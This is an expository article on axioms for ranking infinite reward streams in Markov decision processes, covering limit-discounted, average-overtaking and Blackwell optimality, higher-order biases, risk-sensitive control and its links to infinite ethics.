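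The argument for anonymity applies to rearrangements of finitely many rewards, but not of infinitely many. With c = 0, the delayed stream is (0, 2, 0, 2, ...), which is u with each successive pair of rewards swapped. Any one of these swaps alone leaves a stream equally good, yet u is better than the delayed stream by 1. The limit-discounted order therefore violates strong anonymity, as does every order that satisfies Strong Pareto.

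### From compensation for a delay to a complete ranking

Delaying a reward stream u by one step and giving a reward c in the first step produces the stream (c, u). The compensation for the delay is the value of c that leaves an agent indifferent between u and (c, u). Jonsson and Voorneveld's Compensation Principle is an axiom requiring that if u has an average ū, then (ū, u) is exactly as good as u. The compensation for delaying the stream (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) is therefore 1.

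Their second axiom is additivity. If u is at least as good as v, then u + α is at least as good as v + α for every bounded stream α. Under additivity, the ranking of u and v depends only on the difference u − v. In welfare economics, the axiom reflects the assumption that the zero point of the utility scale can move from one period to the next without affecting the ranking.

Jonsson and Voorneveld proved that these two axioms and Strong Pareto determine the ranking of any two streams u and v whose difference is summable or eventually periodic. In the main case, the running totals s = (s1, s2, ...) of u − v are bounded and have an average s̄.

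1. Each difference u_t − v_t is s_t minus the previous running total, so u − v = s − (0, s). By additivity, u is at least as good as v exactly when s is at least as good as (0, s).
2. By the Compensation Principle, s is as good as (s̄, s). It remains to compare (s̄, s) with (0, s).
3. These two streams differ only in their first entry. By Strong Pareto, the first is at least as good as the second exactly when s̄ is at least 0.

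The average of the running totals is the Cesàro sum of the differences. By Frobenius's theorem, this sum equals the Abel sum, which is the limit that the limit-discounted order uses. For the delayed stream, the running totals s are (2 − c, −c, 2 − c, ...) and their average s̄ is 1 − c, as before.

The running totals are unbounded when the streams have different averages. Suppose u has the higher average. Jonsson and Voorneveld subtract a regular amount from u, just large enough to equalise the averages, and start late enough that u's running total has already built up a lead over v's. From some point on, the reduced stream's running total is still at least as large as v's, so by the first case the reduced stream is at least as good as v. By Strong Pareto, the original u is strictly better than the reduced stream, and hence than v.

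Anonymity follows from the three axioms. Swapping two rewards in a stream gives a new stream whose difference from the original has nonzero running totals for only finitely many steps, so the long-run average of those totals is 0 and the two streams are equally good.

In an MDP, the difference between two streams often has both a repeating part and an exponentially shrinking remainder, so it may be neither summable nor eventually periodic. Jonsson's 2017 paper extended the theorem to such differences, and therefore to all streams from stationary policies in finite MDPs. It also states without proof that the result holds for policies that eventually repeat a fixed cycle of decision rules.

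### What five weaker axioms rule out

In *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, Jonsson also considers what follows without the Compensation Principle. The paper begins with five axioms: Strong Pareto, anonymity, additivity, stationarity and continuity. Stationarity, which Koopmans proposed in 1960, requires that two streams keep their ranking when the same first reward is added to the front of both. It concerns preferences and is unrelated to stationary policies.

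Continuity relaxes a condition from William Brock's 1970 characterisation of the overtaking criterion. It compares two streams, u and v, by replacing every reward after time n with 0 in both. If the shortened u is strictly better than the shortened v for every sufficiently large n, then u must be at least as good as v. The axiom is meant to keep the ranking of infinite streams from contradicting the ranking of very long finite ones. The average-reward criterion satisfies it trivially, since it never ranks one shortened stream strictly above another.

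These axioms already limit what the agent can choose in the three-state example. Suppose an order satisfies them and ranks u = (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) at least as high as (c, u).

By stationarity, we can put c in front of both u and (c, u), so (c, u) is at least as good as (c, c, u). Hence u is at least as good as (c, c, u). Since u repeats every two steps, it agrees with (c, c, u) from the third reward on. The first two rewards are 2, 0 in u and c, c in (c, c, u).

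Under Strong Pareto, anonymity and additivity, streams that differ at only finitely many times must be ranked by their total rewards at those times. For example, (x, y, 0, ...) is as good as (x + y, 0, 0, ...), by the argument used to spread out a one-time reward under Nakamura's axioms. An order that satisfies the axioms can therefore select the first action only if 2 is at least 2c, which means c is at most 1. The same argument in reverse rules out the second action when c is below 1.

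Jonsson's first theorem generalises this to all stationary policies in finite MDPs. If a policy is optimal among the stationary ones under any order that satisfies the five axioms, it is average overtaking optimal among them, and hence bias optimal. The proof again starts from the running totals s of u − v. When the gains are equal, u is at least as good as v only if s is at least as good as (0, s). An argument like the one above then shows that s̄, which is the first policy's bias minus the second's, cannot be negative. When the gains differ, the five axioms imply that the policy with the larger gain is strictly better.

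The argument needs continuity because the running totals may approach their cycle without ever reaching it, so the streams never agree exactly. The proof then requires the average of s over any sufficiently long window to be close to s̄, wherever the window starts. The stream 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … has an average of 1/2 but doesn't satisfy this condition, because it contains arbitrarily long runs of 0s. Running totals from two stationary policies with equal gains always satisfy it.

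The theorem does not guarantee that an order selects an action. Overtaking satisfies all five axioms but selects neither action when c is strictly between 0 and 2. Jonsson gives two ways to guarantee a choice. The first adds two axioms to the five: the order must rank every pair of streams from stationary policies, and if u with a bonus at the first step is at least as good as v however small the bonus, then u itself must be too. Jonsson concedes that necessity, rather than any normative or economic reason, motivates these additions. The second keeps only Strong Pareto, additivity and the Compensation Principle. Under either set of axioms, the order agrees with average overtaking on all streams from stationary policies, and an optimal stationary policy exists.

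An order that violates only one of the five axioms can show that the theorem needs that axiom. Discounting at γ = 0.5 violates only anonymity, and at c = 1.2 it selects the first action although the second has the larger bias. An order that compares running totals only after even numbers of steps violates only stationarity. It would select the second action at c = 0.5, because u is always 0.5 behind at those times. If both streams began with the same extra reward, the original odd steps would become even, and the ranking would reverse. Jonsson could not find an order that shows the theorem needs continuity.

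The theorem covers only comparisons among stationary policies. Jonsson could not determine whether it holds in finite MDPs when the agent may also use non-stationary policies, because the proof depends on averages and such a policy can produce a stream without one. Jonsson proves a result in the opposite direction for all policies, with no restriction on the number of states or actions. This result uses an extension of the Compensation Principle to streams without an average, which requires, among other things, that the upper limit of the running average be enough to make up for a delay. Under any order that satisfies this extended axiom, Strong Pareto and additivity, every average overtaking optimal policy is optimal. It remains open whether the original five axioms could also make other policies optimal.

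### Is the average the right price for a delay?

The three-axiom theorem relies mostly on the Compensation Principle. Given additivity, the principle is equivalent to assuming that a series of differences has value 0 whenever its running totals are bounded and average 0. This is close to assuming Cesàro summation outright, so anyone who doubts that 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... should count as 1/2 has the same reason to doubt the principle.

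Simple cases support the principle. If u gives a reward of 3 at every step, Strong Pareto alone makes (c, u) worse than u for c below 3 and better for c above 3. If u has only finitely many nonzero rewards, (0, u) rearranges finitely many entries of u, so anonymity makes the two equally good, and the average of u is 0. For streams that eventually repeat, Jonsson and Voorneveld show that under Strong Pareto, anonymity, additivity and stationarity, only the average can be a value of c that makes (c, u) and u equally good. They do not show that such a c must exist, and under overtaking none exists for u = (2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The principle therefore adds the assumption that some such c exists.

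The version with occasional failures supports that assumption, since overtaking itself sets a threshold for c there, and the threshold tends to 1 as failures become rarer. Uncertainty about when the process will end also supports it. At c = 1, u is 1 ahead after odd numbers of steps and 1 behind after even numbers, so if the process ends at some distant time that is as likely to be odd as even, the expected lead is 0. But if the process is a machine on a two-step cycle that its owner will only ever shut down at the end of a cycle, the owner knows that the last step will be even. That owner should accept the delay for any c above 0, so the principle is a poor guide in this case.

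Critics who accept some infinite rearrangements have a more basic objection. Jonsson and Voorneveld cite several economists who advocate anonymity axioms that make a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) equally good. On that view the delay loses nothing, whereas under the Compensation Principle it loses 1/2. But as other authors have pointed out, anyone who treats the two streams as equally good must give up stationarity or Strong Pareto. Note that b = (0, a) and a = (1, b). If a and b are equally good, stationarity makes (1, a) as good as (1, b), which is a. But (0, a) is b, which is also as good as a. So (1, a) and (0, a) are equally good, which violates Strong Pareto.

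Some theorists accept that consequence. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022) relate their criterion to other strongly anonymous utilitarian criteria and show that it leads to an efficient and sustainable stream in Ramsey's model of saving. Ng (1995), in *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, instead argues that the conflict comes from misapplying time neutrality to infinite permutations.

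Overtaking and catching-up depend on the order of generations in time, and *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) questions whether this fits Ramsey's reasons for impartiality. Average overtaking and the limit-discounted order depend on the same ordering. The objection is much weaker for a single agent, whose rewards arrive one after another, than for a population with no natural order.

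Rewards that become increasingly rare are a harder test. Let u give a reward of 1 at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise, and compare it with (0, u). The running total of u is 1 ahead at each of those times and level at all others, so the catching-up criterion ranks u strictly higher. But the average of u is 0, so under the Compensation Principle the delay does not lower the stream's value, and the limit-discounted order ranks the streams as equally good. Anyone who thinks a recurring lead that never reverses should count has a reason to reject the principle. This conflict does not arise for stationary policies in a finite MDP, since none of them produces such a stream.

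A different approach to infinite totals gives the same threshold, though less rigorously. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) assigns streams totals in the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small quantities. The stream 1 + 1 + 1 + ... has an infinite value ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + ... has the value 2ω. A total depends on the whole sequence of running totals and on an ultrafilter, which is a rule for which sets of times count as large.

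Each ultrafilter counts either the odd times or the even times as large, but not both, so the total of u − v for the delayed stream is 2 − c under some ultrafilters and −c under others. Ord notes that requiring a ranking to hold under all ultrafilters gives the same partial order as overtaking, so the gap between 0 and 2 remains. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) points to this underdetermined choice of ultrafilter as a new problem introduced by Ord's solution.

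Ord suggests that one might average over the ultrafilters, giving odd and even times equal weight. In the three-state example this would give 1 − c, the limit-discounted answer. Ord also finds that this averaging and Abel summation both give 1/4 for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., but leaves the idea as a possibility because a suitable average is hard to define.

Ord also argues that delaying a stream can make it worse. Delaying (1, 2, 3, ...) by a step gives (0, 1, 2, 3, ...), which is 1 lower at every time and therefore worse under any version of the Pareto principle. This counters the objection that a neutral extra step at the start should never matter, but it does not show that delaying a repeating stream should lower its value by the stream's average. In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, Schmied welcomes Ord's approach but still considers its violation of infinite anonymity a serious problem.

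### A claim about practical infinite ethics

Infinite ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinitely many people or last forever. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a LessWrong post, presented Jonsson's result as a large step forward in this field. The post points out that the limit-discounted order, which it calls limit-discounted utilitarianism, can compare any two streams from stationary policies in finite MDPs. It suggests that a decision-maker may never need to compare any others, perhaps because a brain has finitely many neurons and so finitely many states.

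The first part is correct, but the ranking was not new. Blackwell had already established in 1962 that optimal stationary policies exist, and the expansion of discounted value into gain and bias ranks every pair of them. Jonsson contributed the argument from axioms, which shows that anyone who accepts Strong Pareto, additivity and the Compensation Principle has to rank these streams this way.

The second part claims much more than the theorems prove. The state of an MDP must determine the current reward and the probabilities of what happens next, so it must describe everything that affects the rewards. A finite brain limits what a person can perceive and remember, but it does not make the rest of the world finite. In a world with ever more people, or with a clock that never repeats, even a very simple agent could face a stream like the one that gives rewards at times 2, 4, 8 and so on, or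 pairs of streams that the limit-discounted order cannot rank.

Another limitation mentioned in the post is that the rewards have to stay constant. In the post's example, someone learns that insects are more conscious than expected and then gives more weight to their suffering. A commenter replied that some models include the agent's beliefs about the rewards in the state. But an agent that keeps learning can pass through infinitely many beliefs, in which case the enlarged model is no longer a finite MDP.

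The same commenter objected that discounting gives almost no weight to anything beyond some horizon, so a tiny early loss could outweigh a permanent later improvement. This is true at any fixed discount factor, but not in the limit as the factor approaches 1, where a permanent improvement of fixed size always outweighs a finite loss. Taking the limit does not solve a problem raised in a separate comment, which is that the method needs rewards in a definite order, like that of moments in time, and infinitely many people scattered through space have no such order.

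## The same total reward received sooner or later

The reward streams (1, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) contain the same reward, one step apart. Swapping the first two entries turns one stream into the other, so anonymity requires ranking them equally. Their discounted values are 1 and γ. The difference, 1 − γ, is positive for every γ below 1 and tends to 0 as γ rises to 1. The limit-discounted order depends only on this limit, so it ranks the two streams equally. The Blackwell order ranks the earlier reward strictly higher and therefore violates anonymity.

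*An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) describes Blackwell optimality as slightly stronger than bias optimality. In this example, it is stronger because it requires choosing the earlier of two equal rewards.

The same thing can happen when the rewards are spread over time. In the job example, "work" pays 1 and then ends the job with probability 1/2. Suppose that the alternative is now to "sell", which pays 2 and ends the job at once. Selling gives the stream (2, 0, 0, ...), and always working gives the expected rewards 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Both streams total 2, so both policies have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2. Their discounted values are 2 and 2/(2 − γ), which differ by

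2(1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

Selling is ahead by 0.67 at γ = 0.5, by 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.02 at γ = 0.99. Both policies are bias optimal, but only selling is Blackwell optimal.

### Expanding the discounted value

In the formula V_γ = g/(1 − γ) + h + e(γ), the vanishing term e(γ) contains everything beyond the gain g and the bias h. Comparing policies with the same gain and bias therefore requires expanding e(γ).

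Let u_t be the expected reward at time t under a stationary policy, and let d_t = u_t − g be its deviation from the gain. Let ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is the interest rate that corresponds to the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, for example, ρ is about 11%. Since γ = 1/(1 + ρ), the binomial series gives

γ^t = 1 − tρ + [t(t + 1)/2]ρ² − ...

The sum of γ^t u_t over all times is γV_γ. The constant g contributes g(γ + γ² + ...) = g/ρ to this sum. Substituting the series into the deviations gives the rest:

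γV_γ = g/ρ + h + ρh₂ + ρ²h₃ + ...,

where

- h = d1 + d2 + d3 + ... is the bias,
- h₂ = −(d1 + 2d2 + 3d3 + ...),
- h₃ = d1 + 3d2 + 6d3 + ..., and so on.

If the deviations shrink exponentially, these sums all converge and the expansion holds for small enough ρ. If the rewards keep cycling, the values come from Abel summation. For example, the stream (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) has h₂ = −(1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ...) = −1/4. Dividing the expansion by γ gives the shorter formula with e(γ).

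In the two-state example, "always collect" started from low has gain g = 4/3, bias h = −5/9 and h₂ = 25/27. At γ = 0.9, the exact value of γV_γ is 11.53. The gain and bias terms sum to 11.44, and adding ρh₂ brings the total to 11.55.

According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Veinott used the full series in 1969 to compute policies that are optimal under increasingly selective criteria. When ρ is small enough, each term outweighs all the terms after it, so policies that tie on gain and bias are compared on h₂, then h₃, and so on until they differ. Veinott's n-discount criterion ends this comparison at the coefficient of ρ^n, which is the gain when n = −1 and the bias when n = 0. Blackwell optimality extends the comparison to all the coefficients.

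### What the second-order bias measures

Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, call h₂ the second-order bias. They point out that the ordinary bias weights rewards at all times equally, whereas h₂ multiplies a reward at time t by −t, so maximising h₂ favours earlier reward.

The second-order bias h₂ is also the bias when −h is the reward in each state. In the job example, h is the expected reward still to come, and h₂ is minus the sum of this expected amount over all steps. If the agent sells, the amount is 2 at the first step and 0 afterwards, so h₂ = −2. If it always works, the expected amounts are 2, 1, 1/2 and so on, so h₂ = −4. Selling therefore has the higher h₂ by 2, which matches the discounted difference of about 2(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1.

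Cao and Zhang derive the whole sequence of higher-order biases without discounting and show that maximising them in order, up to order n + 1, is equivalent to n-discount optimality. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define Blackwell-optimal policies without a discount factor, as those that are optimal at every order. So the preference for early reward appears even if one starts with the undiscounted average, rather than with discounted problems, and repeatedly breaks ties by the next bias.

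### Where the axioms fall in the hierarchy

Each n-discount criterion can also rank reward streams u and v directly, by the lower limit of V_γ(u − v)/(1 − γ)^n as γ approaches 1. The earlier cases show that the first level, the gain, satisfies only anonymity, while the second, the bias, satisfies both axioms. The higher levels can be checked with a short calculation.

Strong Pareto still holds there, because dividing by (1 − γ)^n only magnifies an improvement.

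Anonymity fails at n = 1 because every swap of two unequal rewards changes the ranking. If a swap moves an amount x from time t to an earlier time s, the discounted value rises by about x(t − s)(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1. Dividing by 1 − γ leaves x(t − s), the amount moved times the number of steps between the two times.

| Criterion | Last quantity compared | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | (1, 0, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, ...) |
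|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = −1 | gain | fails | holds | tie |
| n = 0 | bias | holds | holds | tie |
| n = 1 | second-order bias | holds | fails | earlier reward |
| Blackwell | none; continues through all orders | holds | fails | earlier reward |

Only n = 0 satisfies both axioms. At higher levels, the ranking can also depend on how rewards are spread around their average time. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 0, ...) both total 2, and their rewards arrive at time 2 on average, so they tie at n = 1. Their discounted difference is 1 − 2γ + γ² = (1 − γ)², so the spread-out stream is strictly better at n = 2 and under the Blackwell order. Few people who dislike waiting would specifically want the spread-out stream to rank higher. It does so because the discounting curve falls more steeply between times 1 and 2 than between times 2 and 3.

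A finite MDP needs only some of these levels. Kallenberg's bound for N states is n = N − 1. A sharper bound, which Cao and Zhang attribute to Veinott, replaces the 1 with the number of recurrent classes, the closed groups of states that the process keeps revisiting. The job example has two states, "employed" and "ended", and one recurrent class, so n = 1, the level at which selling beats working, is enough.

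The Blackwell order also violates Jonsson and Voorneveld's Compensation Principle. It does not rank (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and the delayed stream as equal at c = 1, so no value of c compensates exactly for the delay.

Jonsson's continuity axiom fails as well. It concerns streams cut off after n steps, with zeros from then on. Suppose the differences u − v are −1, 5/4, −1/8, −1/16, −1/32 and so on. The running totals are −1, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ..., so the Blackwell order ranks the shortened u strictly above the shortened v at every cut-off from the second step on. The full streams have equal totals, but V_γ(u − v) is negative for every γ below 1 because the initial deficit of 1 outweighs the later leads, which sum to only 1/2. The Blackwell order therefore ranks the full stream v above u.

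The Blackwell order violates two of Jonsson's five axioms, anonymity and continuity, but its optimal policies are still bias optimal. The five axioms are therefore sufficient for bias optimality but not necessary.

### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy exists

Blackwell's existence theorem means that in a finite MDP the best policy eventually stops changing as γ rises to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives a proof in two main steps, based on a textbook by Martin Puterman.

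The first step shows that two policies can change places only finitely often. A stationary policy with transition matrix P and reward vector r has discounted values that satisfy

V = r + γPV,

which is one linear equation for each state. Cramer's rule expresses the solution for each state as a ratio of two determinants, and each determinant is a polynomial in γ. The difference between two policies' values from the same state is then also a ratio of polynomials. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many values of γ.

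In the two-state example, the values from the low state are

- always collect: (1 − 0.2γ)/[(1 − γ)(1 − 0.4γ)],
- always climb: 2γ/[(1 − γ)(1 + 0.4γ)].

Subtracting the first from the second gives a fraction whose numerator, −1 + 1.8γ − 0.72γ², is zero at γ = 5/6, the threshold found earlier, and at γ = 5/3. Only 5/6 is a possible discount factor, so the ranking of the two policies reverses once.

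The second step finds a discount factor above which the ranking of stationary policies does not change. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies and starting states, so there are finitely many crossing points, and the largest lies below 1. Suppose π is a stationary policy that is optimal from every state at some discount factor above the largest crossing point. If another stationary policy had a higher value than π at a higher discount factor, their values would have to cross above the largest crossing point, which is impossible. So π remains optimal as the discount factor rises towards 1. No non-stationary policy does better, because at every discount factor some stationary policy does at least as well as any other policy.

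The argument also shows that the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with a stationary policy that is optimal throughout. Dewanto and Gallagher credit this result to Smallwood (1966). The proof does not give the value of the last crossing point, which can be so close to 1 that it is hard to find.

The proof needs a finite model. Suppose an agent can take a single payment of 2 − 1/k at any step k. The state has to record the step, so there are infinitely many states. The discounted value of taking the payment at step k is γ^(k−1)(2 − 1/k). The best step is 7 at γ = 0.99 and 71 at γ = 0.9999, and it grows without limit as γ rises to 1. Each discount factor has an optimal policy, but no single policy is optimal for all factors close to 1.

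### How much reward the preference for earliness can cost

A Blackwell-optimal policy never gives up gain or bias to obtain reward earlier. If π is Blackwell optimal, then for any policy π′, V_γ(π) ≥ V_γ(π′) for every γ close enough to 1. By the expansion, π′ cannot have a larger gain than π, or a larger bias if their gains are equal. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore bias optimal, and the IISc lecture proves that they all have the same gain and bias.

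The preference for the earlier reward reverses if the later one is even slightly larger. The sequence (0, 1.01, 0, ...) has a higher discounted value than (1, 0, 0, ...) when γ is above 1/1.01, or about 0.990, so the Blackwell order ranks it higher. If the reward of 1.01 arrives 1,000 steps later instead of one, the threshold rises to about 0.99999, but the ranking is the same. No delay is long enough to outweigh even a tiny increase in the total, so Blackwell optimality does not make an agent care about speed in the ordinary sense.

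Because of this weakness, the Blackwell order violates the axiom that Jonsson added to the original five, which concerns arbitrarily small first-step bonuses. The order ranks (ε, 1, 0, ...) above (1, 0, 0, ...) for every positive ε, but when the bonus is exactly zero, it ranks (0, 1, 0, ...) below (1, 0, 0, ...).

The seriousness of the anonymity failure depends on what the ranking is for. If the entries are the welfare of successive generations, Ramsey's objection to discounting applies to the strict preference for the earlier benefit, even if that preference rarely affects which policy is chosen. But a planner who accepts anonymity can still follow a Blackwell-optimal policy, because anonymity conflicts only with the claim that the earlier benefit is better. In a finite MDP, that policy is also optimal under the limit-discounted order, which ranks the tied policies equally and so permits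 any of them.

For a single agent, the preference for earlier reward can be useful. Suppose an agent holds a voucher worth 1. At each step it can redeem the voucher, which ends the process, or wait, which gives no reward and changes nothing. Redeeming at step 1, step 2 or step 500 gives the same total, so any single postponement makes no difference under the limit-discounted order. But an agent that postpones at every step ends up with nothing.

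The average-reward optimality equation does not rule out waiting for ever. With a gain of 0 and h = 1 while the agent holds the voucher, redeeming is worth 1 + 0 and waiting is worth 0 + 1, so an agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never redeems. "Always redeem" has a higher bias than "always wait" (1 against 0), but identifying it as better requires the third optimality equation used in the queueing example, under which waiting for ever averages −1 and redeeming averages 0. A discount factor γ below 1 prevents the tie, because waiting one step reduces the voucher's value from 1 to γ.

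### Agents that are averse to risk

All of these criteria rank policies by expected reward. *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2024) extends part of the theory to agents that also care about risk. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) explains why the classical definition does not apply directly to such agents.

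Both papers replace the expected value of a random total Z with its entropic utility,

(1/θ) ln E[e^(θZ)].

A negative θ represents risk aversion and a positive θ risk seeking. As θ tends to 0, the formula tends to the expected value. At θ = −1, the even chance of 1 or 4 from the earlier example is worth 1.64, so the agent prefers the sure 2.

Discounting a future reward shrinks its risk as well as its size. The entropic utility of γZ with risk parameter θ equals γ times the utility of Z with parameter γθ. An agent with parameter θ therefore evaluates a gamble at step t as if its parameter were θγ^(t−1). This tends to 0 as t grows, so the agent plans to become almost risk-neutral in the distant future.

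Suppose the agent chooses at every step between a sure reward of 2 and an even chance of 1 or 4, with all gambles independent. The sure reward is better when the parameter is below about −0.48, and the gamble is better above that. With θ = −1 and γ = 0.9, the optimal plan is to take the sure reward for 7 steps and gamble from then on. The agent switches after 73 steps at γ = 0.99 and after 732 at γ = 0.999.

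In this example no single policy stays optimal for all γ close to 1, so there is no Blackwell-optimal policy in the original sense. The optimal plans still approach a limit as γ approaches 1, because at any fixed step the agent takes the sure reward once γ is high enough. The limiting plan, which takes the sure reward at every step, is also optimal for the undiscounted risk-sensitive average, which divides the entropic utility of the first n rewards by n and lets n grow.

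Bäuerle and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for finite MDPs, assuming that the process mixes well enough under every policy for the influence of the starting state to fade. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, applying the discounted plan's rule for step n at every step gives a stationary policy that is optimal for the risk-sensitive average. How close the discount factor must be can depend on n.

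The proof is by contradiction. It can't use ratios of polynomials, because the values now involve exponentials and logarithms, and it can't restrict attention to finitely many stationary policies. If the theorem failed at some step, there would be discount factors approaching 1 at which the rule for that step was not optimal for the average. There are only finitely many rules, so one of them would recur infinitely often. Taking the limit of the discounted optimality equation along the factors where it recurs shows that this rule solves the equation for the average and is therefore optimal, which is a contradiction.

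The threshold depends on the step. In the gambling example, every discounted plan ends in endless gambling, even at γ = 0.999, so a plan's distant future is a poor guide to the undiscounted problem. Pitera and Stettner call this eventual behaviour ultimate stationarity, and note that it can lead to entirely different policies from the Blackwell property. Ultimate stationarity concerns what happens after many steps at a fixed discount factor, while the Blackwell property concerns what happens as the discount factor rises to 1.

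The risk-sensitive theorem is also weaker than Blackwell's because it guarantees an optimal long-run average, which corresponds to n = −1 in the hierarchy, but does not guarantee optimal bias. An agent with θ = −1 has a good reason to sell the job, since it values the uncertain total from working at only 1.49, compared with 2 from selling. But the risk-sensitive average is 0 for both policies, so they rank equally under that criterion.

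## Reward streams that no explicit rule can rank

The limit-discounted order ranks every pair of streams that stationary policies can produce in a finite MDP, but it can't rank every pair of bounded streams. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, describe a stream that leads to a counterexample. It uses the factorials k! = 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. The stream a is 0 from time k! up to, but not including, time 2k!, for every k, and 1 at all other times:

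a = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, ...).

The running average of the stream a does not converge. Just before time 2k!, the latest run of zeros makes up half of the rewards so far, so the average is close to 1/2. By time (k + 1)!, that run makes up only about 1/(k + 1) of them, and the average is close to 1.

The discounted average, (1 − γ)V_γ(a), swings less widely. It gives the reward at time t a weight of (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), and these weights add to 1. The run of zeros that starts at k! has a total weight of about x − x², where x = γ^(k!). As γ rises, this weight climbs to 1/4 at x = 1/2 and then falls to 0. For large k, the other runs have almost no weight at that point, because the earlier ones are too short and the later ones too far away. The discounted average therefore dips to about 3/4 once for every large k and returns almost to 1 in between. At x = 1/2, the discounted average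 is 0.68 for k = 10 and 0.743 for k = 100.

Jonsson and Voorneveld use this stream to build a pair that the limit-discounted order cannot compare. Let u = a − (0, a), so that each reward in u is the change in a since the previous step. Then u pays 1 at times 4, 12, 48, 240 and so on, pays −1 at times 6, 24, 120, 720 and so on, and has a running total of a_t at time t. In effect, the agent keeps receiving one unit and handing it back, at longer and longer intervals. Let v = (r, 0, 0, ...) be a single payment at the start. Delaying a stream by one step multiplies its discounted value by γ, so

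V_γ(u − v) = (1 − γ)V_γ(a) − r.

At r = 0.9, this difference takes both positive and negative values at discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, so neither stream is at least as good as the other. The same happens for every r strictly between 3/4 and 1.

| r | Overtaking | Average overtaking | Limit-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no ranking | u | u |
| 0.6 | no ranking | no ranking | u |
| 0.9 | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |
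| 1 | v | v | v |

Since u − v = a − (r, a), the table also shows which rewards r compensate for delaying a by one step. The Compensation Principle sets this reward equal to the stream's average, but a has no average.

A more elaborate rule could still rank this pair, for example by averaging the discounted values over a logarithmic scale of the horizon 1/(1 − γ). Each dip has about the same length on that scale, while the gaps between dips keep growing, so the new average of (1 − γ)V_γ(a) tends to 1. The rule therefore ranks u above v for every r below 1, and it still satisfies Strong Pareto and anonymity. But it fails on streams whose runs grow much faster than the factorials.

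### Why finite MDPs avoid the problem

Under a stationary policy with transition matrix P, the expected reward at time t depends on t only through the power P^(t−1). No eigenvalue of P is larger than 1 in absolute value. In a finite MDP, the eigenvalues of absolute value 1 are roots of unity, so their powers repeat in a cycle, while the powers of the other eigenvalues shrink exponentially. The expected rewards therefore converge exponentially fast to a repeating cycle. The runs in *a* keep getting longer, so *a* never converges to such a cycle.

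With infinitely many states, the state can include the time step, so a stationary policy can produce the reward stream a or u. In a finite MDP, a policy that depends on the time or the history can produce either stream, even with only one state and three actions whose rewards are −1, 0 and 1.

Even when such policies are available, an agent in a finite MDP can still find a best policy. In the one-state example, always taking the action that gives reward 1 is better than every alternative. Howard and Blackwell proved that some deterministic stationary policy has the largest average reward from all starting states at once, a result restated in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019).

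With infinitely many states, the best achievable average can depend on how one takes the limit. Suppose an agent can wait any number of steps k without reward, then collects 1 at each of the next k steps and nothing after that. If only the first n steps count, the best plan is to wait for half of them, for an average of 1/2. With discount factor γ, the best discounted average is the maximum of x − x², where x = γ^k, and it tends to 1/4 as γ rises to 1. The long-run average of every plan is 0.

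*Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (2020) constructs another problem in which the limits of the best finite-horizon and discounted averages differ. It also cites a theorem that the two limits are equal if convergence is uniform over starting states. The waiting example fails this condition because an agent that starts with m payments still to come has an average of 1 for m steps, and m can be arbitrarily large.

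### A problem in which waiting longer is always better

In the previous section, an agent could take a single payment of 2 − 1/k at any step k, and no policy was Blackwell optimal. Every policy had a gain of 0, so all were average-optimal. If the agent instead chooses a payment that recurs forever, there may be no average-optimal policy either.

Suppose that at each step n the agent can either wait, for no reward, or lock in a reward of 1 − 1/n at every step from then on. Locking in at step n gives a gain of 1 − 1/n, so locking in one step later is always better, but never locking in gives a gain of 0. Gains can be arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches it. Randomising over n does not help, because it only averages numbers below 1. The average-reward criterion therefore ranks all the deterministic policies, but no policy is optimal.

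At a fixed discount factor there is a best step. Locking in at step n is worth γ^(n−1)(1 − 1/n)/(1 − γ). The value at step n + 1 divided by the value at step n is

γn²/(n² − 1),

which is at least 1 exactly when n ≤ 1/√(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for best, and at γ = 0.9999 steps 100 and 101 do. The best step grows without limit as γ rises to 1.

At any given step, waiting is the discounted-optimal action once γ is high enough. The discounted-optimal plans therefore converge to waiting forever as γ approaches 1, and waiting forever has the smallest gain of any plan. In the risk-sensitive gambling example, by contrast, the limiting plan was optimal for the long-run average.

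### No real-valued score satisfies both axioms

Scoring every stream with a real number would make every pair comparable, but no real-valued function W satisfies both Strong Pareto and anonymity. Diamond's 1965 theorem rules out continuous functions. According to *Intergenerational equity and stationarity* (Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger, 2010), Diamond credited this theorem to Yaari. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra ruled out discontinuous functions too, even if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. Their proof shows that such a function would require more rational numbers than there are.

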